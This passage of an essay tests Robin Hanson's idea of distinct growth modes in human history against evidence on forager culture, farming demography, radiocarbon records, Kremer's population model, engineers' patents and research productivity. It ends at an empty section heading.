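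Under Malthusian conditions, better skills lead to more people, so this kind of feedback is possible. It could also be weak, because it takes five times as many people to support 21 percent more skill. Weak feedback, together with losses whenever a population shrank or split up, would fit very slow growth. But neither model predicts a doubling time of 250,000 years, or a constant one. To calculate a doubling time, we would need to know how much extra food people got from better skills, and we don't know this for any early population.

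### When skills began to accumulate

Apes learn from one another too. Henrich and colleagues cite a study in which chimpanzee groups with more females had more local customs. This fits the theory, because infants learn from their mothers and females are the ones that move between groups. Among orangutans, the sites with the most opportunities to learn from others had the most customs. But both findings are about the number of customs, and a group can have many customs that a single animal could have invented alone. Social learning is evidently older than humans, but we can't tell from these findings when people began to build on earlier improvements.

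Early stone tools raise the same doubt. Handaxes, the teardrop-shaped tools that early humans made for more than a million years, changed very little. *The acheulean handaxe* questions whether people learned to make them entirely from one another, and compares them to birdsong, which in many species is partly inherited. One reason is that tools began to change much faster after handaxes disappeared, between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. If people learned to make both the old and the new tools by imitation, something else must explain the difference in speed.

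In 2024 the archaeologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault scored the complexity of stone tools from the last 3.3 million years. They found that tools stayed simple until about 600,000 years ago, so for most of that period there is no evidence in the tools that people were building up skills. People may still have had cumulative culture earlier, since wood, hide and knowledge of plants leave few traces, and a simple tool may be part of a complicated way of hunting.

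Hanson's foraging mode starts two million years ago. If cumulative culture began 600,000 years ago, it was missing for the first 70 percent of the foraging mode. By then, on Hanson's figures, the population had already doubled about six of the nearly nine times it would double before farming. Something else would have to explain those six doublings, perhaps the spread of early humans into new lands or the evolution of larger brains.

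It would also mean that the way people accumulated knowledge changed a great deal during a single growth mode. If growth was constant throughout, that is evidence against the knowledge explanation, since better copying should have sped it up. But growth could have sped up noticeably when tools became more complex without showing in Hanson's three population estimates for the era.

Ornaments and other signs of modern behaviour appear at several African sites between about 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, vanish for a time and then return. A fall in population might explain why they vanished, which a genetic improvement in the brain would not easily do. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas used a model like Henrich's to argue that such behaviour appeared when regions became populous enough. Vaesen and colleagues checked this against newer genetic estimates and found that populations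 were shrinking in Africa when the behaviour appeared there, and were at a low in Europe when it appeared there. Henrich and colleagues could reply that contact between groups matters more than their size, but nobody has a good way to measure how often groups met 80,000 years ago.

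## Farming: knowledge that raised population rather than income

Hanson's first explanation for the farming mode was trade in seeds and animals, which spared buyers from learning the breeder's methods. Seed also multiplies, so one bag of better wheat could eventually supply a whole district.

In *A History Of Foom*, Hanson gave several reasons why farming made this kind of trade easier. Farmers stay in one place, so traders can find them. They live closer together, which shortens trading journeys, and they can own heavy equipment that a moving band would have to leave behind. Many crops and animals also do well in a wide range of environments, so an improvement made in one valley could also be useful in distant ones.

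But seed is not much use to a buyer who has never farmed and doesn't know when to sow, how to keep animals off the field or how much grain to save for next year. In Europe, farming spread at least partly because farmers moved. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes them expanding from western Anatolia into a continent of hunter-gatherers. Hanson's mechanism seems to fit the later period better, when farmers could get improved seed from other farmers. Hanson did not measure how much seed moved along trade routes, or how fast.

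Farmers' knowledge may also have done more for growth because it did not use up their food supply. If everybody learns a better way of hunting, the game may run out, whereas a better way of farming leaves more wheat and sheep than before. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* describes this change as replacing predation with a relationship in which both species gain. Farming populations could therefore have grown faster than foraging ones even if farmers were no better at learning from one another.

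### More people, more inventors

Hanson's explanation is about how improvements spread. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, concentrated on how many people there are to think of them, and combined this with Malthus's idea that technology limits population. The model starts with output:

$$Y = A\,P^{\alpha}\,T^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A$ is the level of technology, $P$ is population and $T$ is land. The exponent $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how much extra people add to output. The amount of land is fixed, so we can set $T = 1$ and divide by population to get income per head:

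$$y = \frac{Y}{P} = \frac{A}{P^{1-\alpha}}$$

Better technology raises income and crowding lowers it. In the simplest version, population adjusts at once until income is back at the level $y^*$ at which people just replace themselves. Solving for population gives

$$P = \left(\frac{A}{y^*}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Kremer thought one third was a generous estimate of land's share of output, $1-\alpha$. With that value, doubling $A$ allows the population to grow eightfold. The multiple is large because output per head falls only slowly as population grows, so it takes many more people to use up the gain.

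The last assumption is about invention. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the result. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the number of people, with $b$ standing for each person's inventiveness and a dot for change per year:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = bP$$

Population grows by $1/(1-\alpha)$ percent for every 1 percent improvement in technology, so

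$$\frac{\dot P}{P} = \frac{b}{1-\alpha}\,P$$

In the model, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. This growth is hyperbolic, so the model offers an alternative to the idea of separate growth modes.

In Kremer's model, population grows over the long run only because technology has improved. Income per head stays where it was, so a larger population is no poorer and has more inventors. Kremer agreed that when comparing countries, or after a sudden rise in births, crowding could make people poorer and leave them less time and schooling for invention.

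Growth still accelerates under the less optimistic assumption that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. Growth is then proportional to $P^{\alpha}$, so with $\alpha$ at two thirds, doubling the population speeds up growth by 59 percent instead of 100.

Kremer tested the model on world population figures from one million BC to 1990. In the simplest regression, each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. The table compares growth at exactly that rate with the growth in Kremer's data.

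| Start of period | Population | Growth per year, if proportional | Growth per year, in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.002% | 0.005% |
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| 3000 BC | 14 million | 0.007% | 0.066% |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.026% | 0.139% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.089% | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |

The rule fits growth around 1500 well but underestimates it for early farmers. From 5000 BC to 500 BC, population grew between 4 and 19 times as fast as the rule implies. These errors barely affect the regression because they are only a few hundredths of a percentage point, while modern growth is nearly 2 percent a year. Kremer suggested that people settling new land, or biological evolution, might explain extra growth in early history. Farming could also explain it, if domesticating a few species made many further improvements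 possible. The early population figures are rough, but they suggest that a larger number of inventors does not fully explain the growth of early farming societies.

### Regions cut off by rising seas

When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the sea flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. Kremer treated this as a natural experiment. If the regions began with similar technology and density, the largest would have had the most people, and therefore the most inventions. By 1500, the ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. If all rankings were equally likely, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24.

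Kremer also used the model to predict population density, starting every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre and choosing the inventiveness term to match the Old World.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

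The model correctly predicts little change in Australia and Tasmania, but its predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimate. Kremer found that treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region and starting with 10 million people instead of 4 million raised the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2.

The model fits the Old World only if people are assumed to be more than six times as inventive as in Kremer's regression on world population. With that value, the Old World's population would have been growing by about 1.4 percent a year in 1500 and would have become infinite some 70 years later. The world's population was actually growing by about 0.25 percent a year in 1500. Kremer acknowledged that the required value was too high and that the model is very sensitive to its starting conditions.

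The ranking has another possible explanation. The geographer Jared Diamond argued that farming began earlier where there were more wild species suitable for domestication, and that the size and orientation of the continents affected how it started and spread. Large regions could then have become more advanced because of their plants and animals, even if the number of inventors made no difference. Four regions are too few to tell these explanations apart.

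Britain is a similar, smaller case. The sea cut it off around 5500 BC, and Kremer notes that it fell behind the Continent until immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. This supports the idea that isolated populations miss out on other people's inventions, though here too the knowledge arrived with people who already had it.

### Denser but not richer

Kremer assumed that better technology led to more people rather than higher incomes. Ashraf and Galor tested that assumption and used a model to explain where income settles. In the model, each child has a single parent, and parents spend a fixed share of their income on children. If that share is a quarter and raising a child takes 25 bushels of grain, then at an income of 100 bushels each adult raises one child and the population holds steady.

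Now a new technique doubles income to 200 bushels. Each adult raises two children, so the next generation is twice as large and shares the same land. If land's share of output is one third, income falls to 159 bushels in that generation and 136 in the one after. After five generations, income is 110 bushels and the population is six times its original size. In the end, the population is eight times its original size and income is back at 100 bushels.

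That final income depends only on what a child costs and how much parents choose to spend on children, not on technology. A society where children are expensive would be permanently richer, so "subsistence" in this model need not mean being close to starvation.

To test this, Ashraf and Galor needed a measure of technology that did not depend on population. They used the number of years since most people in a country took up farming, because an early start gave a society longer to develop writing, crafts and cities. Some unseen advantage might have caused both early farming and dense population, so they also used the number of wild species suitable for domestication to predict when farming began. That number should have affected later population density only by affecting when farming began.

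In both versions, countries that had farmed for longer were more densely populated in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Income data exist for far fewer countries, only 31 in 1500. Among those 31, having farmed for twice as long was associated with about 2.5 times the population density but only 12 percent more income, and the income effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. More productive land was also associated with higher density but almost no extra income.

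With only 31 countries, the data can't rule out an income gain of about a third, though even that would be far less than the gain in density. Another worry is that Maddison, the source of the income figures, might have filled gaps by assuming that early societies all lived near subsistence, though he suggested otherwise. When Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to countries with more frequent income data, the estimated effects on income in the years 1 and 1000 rose but remained small.

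The paper also examines changes within countries. Where technology had improved more between 1000 BC and AD 1, population density rose more over the next thousand years, while income was relatively unaffected. This makes it less likely that some permanent feature of certain countries, such as good harbours, produced the whole pattern.

So there is fairly good evidence that farming knowledge mostly raised population. The advantage of an early start shrank over time. In the version based on wild species, 1 percent more time since farming began went with 3.5 percent higher population density in the year 1 but 2.1 percent in 1500. Ashraf and Galor attributed this to diminishing returns. Late starters may also have caught up by adopting crops and methods that others had developed.

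### Did farmers grow faster than foragers?

A one-time jump in the food supply would also have left regions that adopted farming early more densely populated in 1500. Farming was a faster growth mode only if population kept growing at a higher rate.

The main evidence on how fast populations grew comes from radiocarbon dating of charcoal, bone and other organic remains. More people leave more remains, so the number of dated finds from each century roughly tracks population. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, collected 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado and corrected for older material being more likely to have decayed. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the forager population there grew by 0.041 percent a year on average, doubling about every 1,700 years.

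Early farming societies in Europe grew at the same rate, and populations in Australia and in North America as a whole grew at roughly that rate. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming had not sped up long-term population growth, and that something common to all humans, such as the global climate or human biology, must have set the rate.

This is a serious problem for a simple version of the growth-mode claim. These foraging populations grew over 100 times as fast as Hanson's foraging mode and about half as fast as the farming mode. But foragers can't have grown that fast for most of the foraging era. Zahid and colleagues calculated that if the human population had grown at 0.04 percent a year to reach a billion in 1800, only a few people would have been alive 50,000 years ago. Growth must have sped up at some point, and on this evidence it did so for foragers as well as farmers, perhaps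 because the climate became warmer and more stable at the end of the ice age.

The comparison counts each dated site equally, however many people lived there, which understates growth more for farmers than for foragers. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) estimated that an early farming settlement held two to eight times as many people as a forager settlement. If settlements grew by that much over 4,000 years, counting dates alone would miss 0.02 to 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. The true rate for early European farmers could therefore have been up to about twice the forager rate.

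Zahid and colleagues also calculated how sensitive such slow growth is to birth rates. At the death rates of modern foragers, 4.11 births per woman would produce growth of 0.04 percent a year, and 4.15 would produce 0.08 percent. Cemetery studies suggest that farming added about two births per woman. If death rates had stayed the same, population would have doubled about every 45 years. Deaths must therefore have risen almost as much as births, perhaps after a short burst of growth.

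### What the radiocarbon record measures

Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) argued in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* that the data cannot support calculations like this. Most of the recent forager populations they compared grew by between 1.4 and 2 percent a year. At 1 to 3 percent, 100 people would become billions in less than two thousand years, so forager populations must have repeatedly grown quickly and then crashed.

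Tax records from the Sámi, who were then hunters in northern Norway and Finland, show this happening. Their population grew by 1 to 3 percent a year in good periods. In northern Finland it fell sharply between 1577 and 1590, when war parties ravaged some communities, and again between 1645 and 1655, when people complained of hunger and scarce game.

Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a forager population that rose and fell in cycles of 50 to 100 years, and drew 5,000 artificial radiocarbon dates from it. The resulting curve followed the average population, which in the simulation depended on how much food the environment could supply, but showed none of the cycles. The curve rose by about 0.1 percent a year while the environment's productivity rose by about 0.07 percent. On this view, the 0.041 percent measured in Wyoming and Colorado is roughly the rate at which the land came to support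 more people, and we can infer little from it about births and deaths.

Evidence from the American Southwest supports both halves of the argument. Archaeologists there can also date buildings by the rings in their timber. *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest* reports that tree rings and radiocarbon both show the population rising until the late 1200s and then falling rapidly. But the tree rings also show swings of about 150 years that do not appear in the radiocarbon curve.

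This undermines the estimate of births per woman more than it undermines the comparison with farmers, because the radiocarbon curves still seem to capture long-run growth reasonably well. But it changes the explanation for that growth. Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that foragers cannot keep growing unless their environment becomes more productive, whereas farmers can make it more productive themselves. The two groups could have grown at the same rate for a few thousand years for different reasons, but only the farmers could have continued once the climate stopped improving.

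The population of Wyoming and Colorado leveled off about 6,000 years ago and then declined, as this argument predicts. But Zahid and colleagues noted that people may have moved away, and that North America as a whole shows no such decline. Foragers may also have found ways to get more food from the same land. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* describes both foragers and farmers as slowly shifting to diets with more plants, which would have let forager populations grow without any change in the climate.

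### Booms and collapses after farming arrived

Downey and colleagues compared farmers in 24 regions of Europe with the foragers who had lived there before them. They counted years in each region from the arrival of farming, so year zero could be 7,500 years ago in one region and 6,000 years ago in another.

Their first source was skeletons from 101 cemeteries. A growing population has many children, so young people make up a larger share of its dead. They left out children under five, whose bones often go missing. Among the remaining skeletons, the typical share aged 5 to 19 rose from 16 percent for foragers to 27 percent for farmers.

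Their second source was 8,023 radiocarbon dates. Before farming arrived, the forager population was growing by about 0.012 percent a year. The farming population then grew by 0.172 percent a year for 420 years, which was enough to double it. Over the next 840 years it fell by about 20 percent. The cemetery evidence shows much the same pattern, though it is too sparse to confirm the decline.

The farmers' growth averaged about 0.04 percent a year over the whole 1,260 years, the same rate Zahid and colleagues reported for early farming Europe. The two figures are not fully independent, because the archaeologist Stephen Shennan worked on both sets of European estimates.

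| Population | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's foraging mode | 0.0003% | 230,000 years |
| European foragers before farming | 0.012% | 5,600 years |
| Foragers in Wyoming and Colorado | 0.041% | 1,700 years |
| European farmers, first 420 years | 0.172% | 400 years |
| European farmers, boom and decline together | 0.04% | 1,700 years |
| Hanson's farming mode | 0.08% | 900 years |

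Whether farming populations grew faster than foraging ones depends on which foragers you compare them with. Europe's farming population grew more than three times as fast as the foraging population before it, but no faster than that of foragers in the Rocky Mountains, who may still have been filling a continent that people had reached only a few thousand years earlier. The comparison within Europe seems fairer because it holds the region roughly constant. Even there, part of the gain came from farmers replacing foragers, whose numbers fell sharply after farming arrived.

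The cause of the declines is unclear. The European researchers found little connection with climate, and Downey and colleagues suggested that farming had amplified existing population cycles. But *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* links such swings to the climate. Roe and Hinz (2024), in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, looked for the same pattern worldwide. Their preliminary results show declines after farming began in several separate regions but not everywhere, and the size and timing varied a lot. Farming therefore does not automatically lead to collapse, and local conditions must matter.

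### Later global studies

Larger databases have allowed researchers to compare whole continents. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2024) examined eight world regions and found a population take-off in each. Population began to rise about 12,000 years ago in the Middle East, about 8,000 years ago in Europe and East Asia, and about 4,300 years ago in Australia. Growth within these expansions came in waves, and the paper reports that it tended to speed up as population increased, as it did during the Industrial Revolution.

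Australia is the most important case here because its people were still foragers when Europeans arrived, so their population had taken off without farming. The warming at the end of the ice age is not an obvious cause, since the take-off came long afterwards. Perhaps the local environment improved or people found better ways to use it.

*Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* reports that the region's population roughly doubled between about 6,900 and 5,200 years ago, with the main increase just before people first domesticated local plants. Crowding may have pushed them into farming, as Boserup would have expected. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* instead describes a marked rise in population when farming arrived, about 8,100 years ago. The difference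 may be because people in eastern North America had to develop farming themselves, while it reached the central Mediterranean already developed.

Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024), in *A model of long-term population growth*, offer a way to combine these cases. In their model, a population grows until crowding makes it harder to raise children. People then adopt a method they had previously found too demanding, which lets the land supply more food and starts another round of growth. Farming can start such a round, as can other changes in how people get food or organise themselves. If people keep finding useful methods, the rounds together produce roughly steady exponential growth. Freeman and colleagues note that such growth has occurred on nearly every continent, regardless of what people ate.

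This fits the idea that better methods drive growth, but it makes farming less special. It also doesn't explain why farming populations eventually grew so much larger than any population of foragers.

In Kremer's world figures, population grew only from 4 million to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BC, then grew 34-fold by AD 1, doubling about every 980 years. If it had grown by 0.041 percent a year from 10,000 BC, it would have reached about 31 million by 5000 BC. Kremer's figures and the 0.041 percent rate clearly disagree about the early period, and Tallavaara and Jørgensen warn that the prehistoric part of such world series is usually assumed rather than measured.

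But if the world figures are even roughly right, the farming mode took hold several thousand years after the first farmers. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* similarly finds farming's effect on growth hard to detect until the middle of the present warm period. We would expect such a delay if growth depended on a large, shared stock of improved crops and animals, which took time to build up.

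## Industry: knowledge produced by organised research

In *A History Of Foom*, Hanson begins his account of industry with farmers who ran trials and reported the results. He argues that written reports spread improvements much faster than trade in seeds and animals could. Machines suited these reporting networks even better, because a weaver could benefit from a better loom without learning how it was designed.

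On this view, finding improvements became a job for specialists who test, write down and exchange results over long distances. The first scientific journals appeared in the 1660s, professional engineers about a century later, and most company and university research laboratories in the late nineteenth century or after. If this change set the speed of industrial growth, the timing of that growth should match these dates.

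The growth of scientific publishing gives some support. Hanson used figures from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, which show the number of scientific journals doubling about every 15 years. Industry has the same doubling time in the four-term sum, and Hanson suggested that if this model is right, the published paper is nearly the basic unit of growth. Journals were already multiplying at this rate while the world economy was still growing slowly, so rising wealth can't fully explain their growth.

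But almost anything new can grow fast while it is small. The match also holds only for the model Hanson liked less. In the CES model, which he preferred, industry doubles every 6.3 years, faster than any of the counts he quoted from Price. American income per head has doubled only about every 41 years since 1820, so journals have multiplied much faster than the living standards they were supposed to raise.

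### Knowing why and knowing how

The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes propositional knowledge, which is knowing why something works, from prescriptive knowledge, which is knowing how to do it. The fact that air has weight is propositional knowledge, while instructions for building a pump are prescriptive knowledge.

A recipe can work without anyone knowing why. In the early 1800s the French confectioner Nicolas Appert found that food would keep for months if he sealed it in jars and boiled them. Nobody could properly explain this until Louis Pasteur's work on microbes half a century later. In the meantime, canners had to find the right heat and time for each food by trial and error, and when a batch spoiled they could only guess why.

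Techniques also lead to explanations. The first steam engines depended on the discovery that the atmosphere has weight. Engineers then improved the engines for a century with little theory of heat to guide them. The French engineer Sadi Carnot's attempt to find their limits helped to found thermodynamics, which later engine designers used.

Mokyr thinks earlier bursts of invention died out because people knew too little about why their techniques worked, so they soon ran out of improvements they could find by trial and error. *The Rise of the Engineer* (Hanlon, 2022) quotes his remark that the true miracle was that the Industrial Revolution "did not peter out" as earlier waves had. In 2025 Mokyr received half of the Nobel prize in economics for identifying the conditions under which technological progress can sustain growth. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their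 theory of growth through creative destruction, in which new products replace the ones they improve on.

Historians can count the people whose job was to connect explanations with recipes more easily than they can count the explanations and recipes themselves. In 1818 Henry Robinson Palmer told the first meeting of what became the Institution of Civil Engineers that an engineer was "a mediator between the Philosopher and the working Mechanic".

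### The rise of the engineer

Hanlon traced the new profession of engineering through 11,243 British patents from 1700 to 1849. Most patents gave the inventor's occupation, and Hanlon matched names, addresses and subjects by hand to identify patents by the same person. Engineers hardly appear in the patents before 1760. They had a part in about 10 percent of patents in 1800–10, 20 percent in the 1840s and, in a later set of records, 29 percent in the 1860s.

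Engineers appear to have been a different sort of inventor, not just the same sort with a fashionable new label. They averaged 2.1 patents each, compared with 1.5 for all inventors, and worked on a wider range of technologies. Their patents were apparently also more valuable. From the 1850s, keeping a patent in force beyond three years cost £50, when a full-time worker earned about £33 a year. Owners paid this fee for only 18 percent of patents, but the rate was nearly 5 percentage points higher for engineers' patents than for those of inventors outside engineering and manufacturing.

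Some people changed occupation partway through their careers. Joseph Bramah trained as a carpenter, installed water closets, and took out patents as a cabinet maker and then as an engine maker. In 1795 he patented a hydraulic press as an engineer, and his later patents included a beer engine, a planing machine and a fountain pen.

Hanlon compared inventors like Bramah before and after they first called themselves engineers. Afterwards they filed about 0.25 more patents a year, a large rise compared with the average of 0.32. That figure overstates the change, because people could only enter the records as engineers by filing a patent. Excluding the year of the switch, the gain is 0.07 patents a year, and Hanlon expects the true figure to lie between the two. Becoming an engineer may not have caused even that increase, since people may have taken the title after deciding to invent full time.

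In France too, engineers produced more and better patents between 1791 and 1843, but the number of engineers did not rise sharply, and many of them were British. Manufacturers still dominated French invention, as they had in Britain in the mid-eighteenth century. Hanlon suggests that this difference may help explain why Britain pulled ahead.

Growth could also have created the engineers. Hanlon quotes a historian of civil engineering who wrote that before 1760 there were too few large works to keep a body of trained people employed. Canals, docks and factories then gave them steady work. Hanlon's own theory allows for this, because something else has to start the process before specialisation speeds it up. In the theory, full-time inventors get better at inventing, as Adam Smith's specialised workers got better at making pins, and the economy moves from slow growth to fast.

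### When English productivity began to grow

Dating the start of growth is hard because wages can rise without any improvement in methods, as they did after the Black Death. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, allowed for this by following English wages and population together from 1250 to 1870. The simplest version of their method uses the equation

$$W = (1-\alpha)\,A\left(\frac{Z}{L}\right)^{\alpha}$$

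where $W$ is the real wage, $A$ is productivity, $Z$ is the fixed amount of land and $L$ is the number of workers. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. If it is one half, halving the number of workers raises wages by 41 percent while productivity stays the same. If wages rise by more than the change in population can explain, productivity must have grown.

Between 1300 and 1450 England's population halved and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by about 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels. During the seventeenth century wages began to rise relative to the level predicted by population size. The statistical model estimates that productivity growth began in 1600, with none before then.

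Bouscasse and colleagues tried several versions of the model, using the Black Death to measure the effect of crowding. The versions give similar starting dates but very different rates of growth after 1800.

| Version | Productivity growth per decade, 1600–1800 | Productivity growth per decade, after about 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added, importance of land fixed | 3% | 16% |
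| Importance of land falls after 1760 (preferred) | 2% | 5% |
| Preferred version, with changing days of work | 3% | 6% |

The versions give different results because England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860 and wages still rose. If land had remained as important, only enormous gains in productivity could have kept wages up. But coal-fired steam engines needed very little land, unlike the earlier sources of energy, which were wood and the muscles of people and animals. In the preferred version, $\alpha$ falls from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860, and this accounts for much of the growth.

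Bouscasse and colleagues count that shift separately from productivity growth, although the steam engine was itself an invention. A greater difficulty for the knowledge explanation is that one discovery with a very large level effect may have produced part of what looks like faster accumulation of knowledge. The likely ranges for productivity growth in the two periods also overlap in the preferred version, at 1 to 4 percent and 3 to 8 percent a decade. The evidence that productivity growth sped up around 1810 is therefore weaker than the evidence that growth had begun by the seventeenth century.

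The falling importance of land also helps explain why industrial knowledge raised incomes, when farming knowledge had mostly raised population. In the model, the logarithm of the wage eventually settles at

$$\bar w = \frac{\mu}{\alpha\gamma} + \text{constant}$$

where $\mu$ is productivity growth and $\gamma$ is the response of population growth to income. With $\alpha$ at its pre-industrial level, productivity growth of 6 percent a decade would eventually make wages four times as high as they would be with no growth. With $\alpha$ at its 1860 level they would be 19 times as high, even if richer people had gone on having more children.

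Other reconstructions of English growth give different dates. One shows income per head rising slowly from 1270. Another, by the economic historian Gregory Clark, shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with a better-known earlier version of Clark's series to an error that produced a false drop in the 1540s.

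### Improvers before laboratories

If English productivity began to grow around 1600, scientific journals, professional engineers and research laboratories all came too late to have started that growth. Journals appeared about 65 years later, and professional engineers some 160 years later.

People who learned their trade in a workshop did much of the inventing in the early Industrial Revolution. Manufacturers and craftsmen account for 38 percent of the inventor entries in Hanlon's patent data up to 1849, and engineers for 14 percent. Patents were expensive before 1852, so the records probably miss many small improvements that craftsmen made.

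Defenders of the knowledge explanation can reply that networks of improvers existed before they became professions and institutions. Hanson's farmers are an example, and craftsmen can exchange results too. Bouscasse and colleagues include printing and the spread of literacy among the possible causes of growth around 1600, and both would have helped such networks.

This reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. Scotland's Society of Improvers, one of the earliest farming societies, was founded only in 1723, so books, letters and conversation would have to explain the first century of growth. Printing had also reached much of Europe well before 1600, so it doesn't explain why English productivity began to grow when it did. Bouscasse and colleagues list the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, the rise of independent farmers and expanding trade as other possible causes, but their method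 can't show which of them were responsible.

Organised invention fits the later speed-up in productivity growth better than the start of that growth. Productivity first grew by 2 percent a decade, a rate that doubles it every 350 years, and later by 5 percent, which doubles it every 140. The faster growth began at about the time engineers became common in the patent records.

Company laboratories did not noticeably raise the rate of American economic growth. Income per head has kept to nearly the same trend since the 1860s, before such laboratories were common, though they may have helped keep growth from slowing. Independent inventors also had some advantages over them. Invention & Technology's *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?* contrasts laboratory scientists with Elmer Sperry, who earned more than 350 patents in fields from mining machinery to gyroscopes and could change direction freely,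 while large organisations tend to stick to a course once they have committed people and money to it.

### The research equation

Economists describe organised research with an equation for how fast new ideas appear. In Romer's version,

$$\dot A = \delta H A, \qquad \frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta H$$

where $A$ is the stock of ideas, $\dot A$ is the number of new ideas a year, $H$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is how productive they are. Each researcher finds more new ideas when there are more old ones to build on, so a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing at a constant percentage rate. The equation works like Kremer's for early populations, except that only researchers invent.

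It also implies that a country with twice as many researchers should grow twice as fast. Because American growth had not risen with research effort, Charles Jones changed the equation to

$$\dot A = \delta H A^{1-\beta}, \qquad \frac{\dot A}{A} = \frac{\delta H}{A^{\beta}}.$$

When $\beta$ is above zero, the same number of researchers produces a smaller percentage gain as knowledge accumulates. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, old ideas still help people find new ones, though less than Romer assumed. If it is above 1, each researcher finds fewer new ideas than before, perhaps because earlier researchers have taken the easy ones. For knowledge to keep growing at a constant rate, the number of researchers has to grow too:

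$$g_A = \frac{g_H}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 2$ and the number of researchers growing by 3 percent a year, knowledge grows by 1.5 percent a year. Suppose a government then doubles the number of researchers overnight.

| Growth of knowledge per year | Just after | 50 years later | 100 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer, number of researchers then fixed | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Jones, number of researchers then grows 3% a year | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
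| Jones, number of researchers then fixed | 3.0% | 0.75% | 0.4% |

Doubling the number of researchers has a growth effect in Romer's equation and only a level effect in Jones's.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested Romer's equation, which implies that the growth rate divided by the number of researchers should be constant. The paper found that this ratio had fallen sharply in a range of industries, products and firms. The number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping this up took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, the ratio fell by about 5 percent a year, or by half every 14 years.

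The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* accepts the findings but questions how surprising they are. If growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930, the American economy would now be growing by 50 percent a year. A successful young company hires more staff as it grows, and nobody calls them unproductive because the company's percentage growth hasn't risen with their number. This is a fair objection to reading the findings as a decline in science, but they still count against Romer's equation, which does predict runaway growth.

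Later studies suggest that the fall in research productivity is partly temporary. The share of Americans working in research has roughly tripled since the 1960s, and some of the newcomers may be less suited to it. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, found that people who left research for other work had been earning less than the researchers who stayed. Using this and other data on pay, they estimated that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. The estimate depends on pay being a good guide to research ability.

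Once the share of researchers stops rising, this dilution should stop too. Accounting for it multiplies the long-run growth rate that Jones's model predicts by 1.85, adding half a percentage point. Those figures imply an increase from about 0.6 to 1.1 percent a year, still well below the US average of 1.7 percent since 1820.

Studies of individual firms also face the problem of how to count ideas. Bloom and colleagues in effect defined an idea as whatever raises output by a given percentage. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead, using records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. Research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, much as Bloom and colleagues had found, but patents per research dollar rose. In the late 1970s, a 10 percent increase in a firm's research spending was associated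 with 2.6 percent more patents. By the 2010s, the figure was 4.8 percent.

The link between patents and growth in sales per worker did not weaken either. The part of that growth not explained by firms' patents fell, and Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be gaining less from each other's ideas. Their results don't rule out that ideas are getting harder to find, because many useful ideas are never patented, and those may have become scarce.

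Creative destruction could explain why research can earn a firm high returns while benefiting the economy less. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, estimated that an extra dollar of accumulated research in American manufacturing was bringing firms about twice as much revenue as in the 1970s. They concluded that new products must also be going out of date faster. VisiCalc, the first widely used spreadsheet program, appeared in 1979. It soon had more than 18 rivals, and Lotus displaced it within a few years. Lotus gained partly at VisiCalc's expense, so adding up firms' returns would overstate the economy's gain.

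### Whether industry has a growth rate of its own

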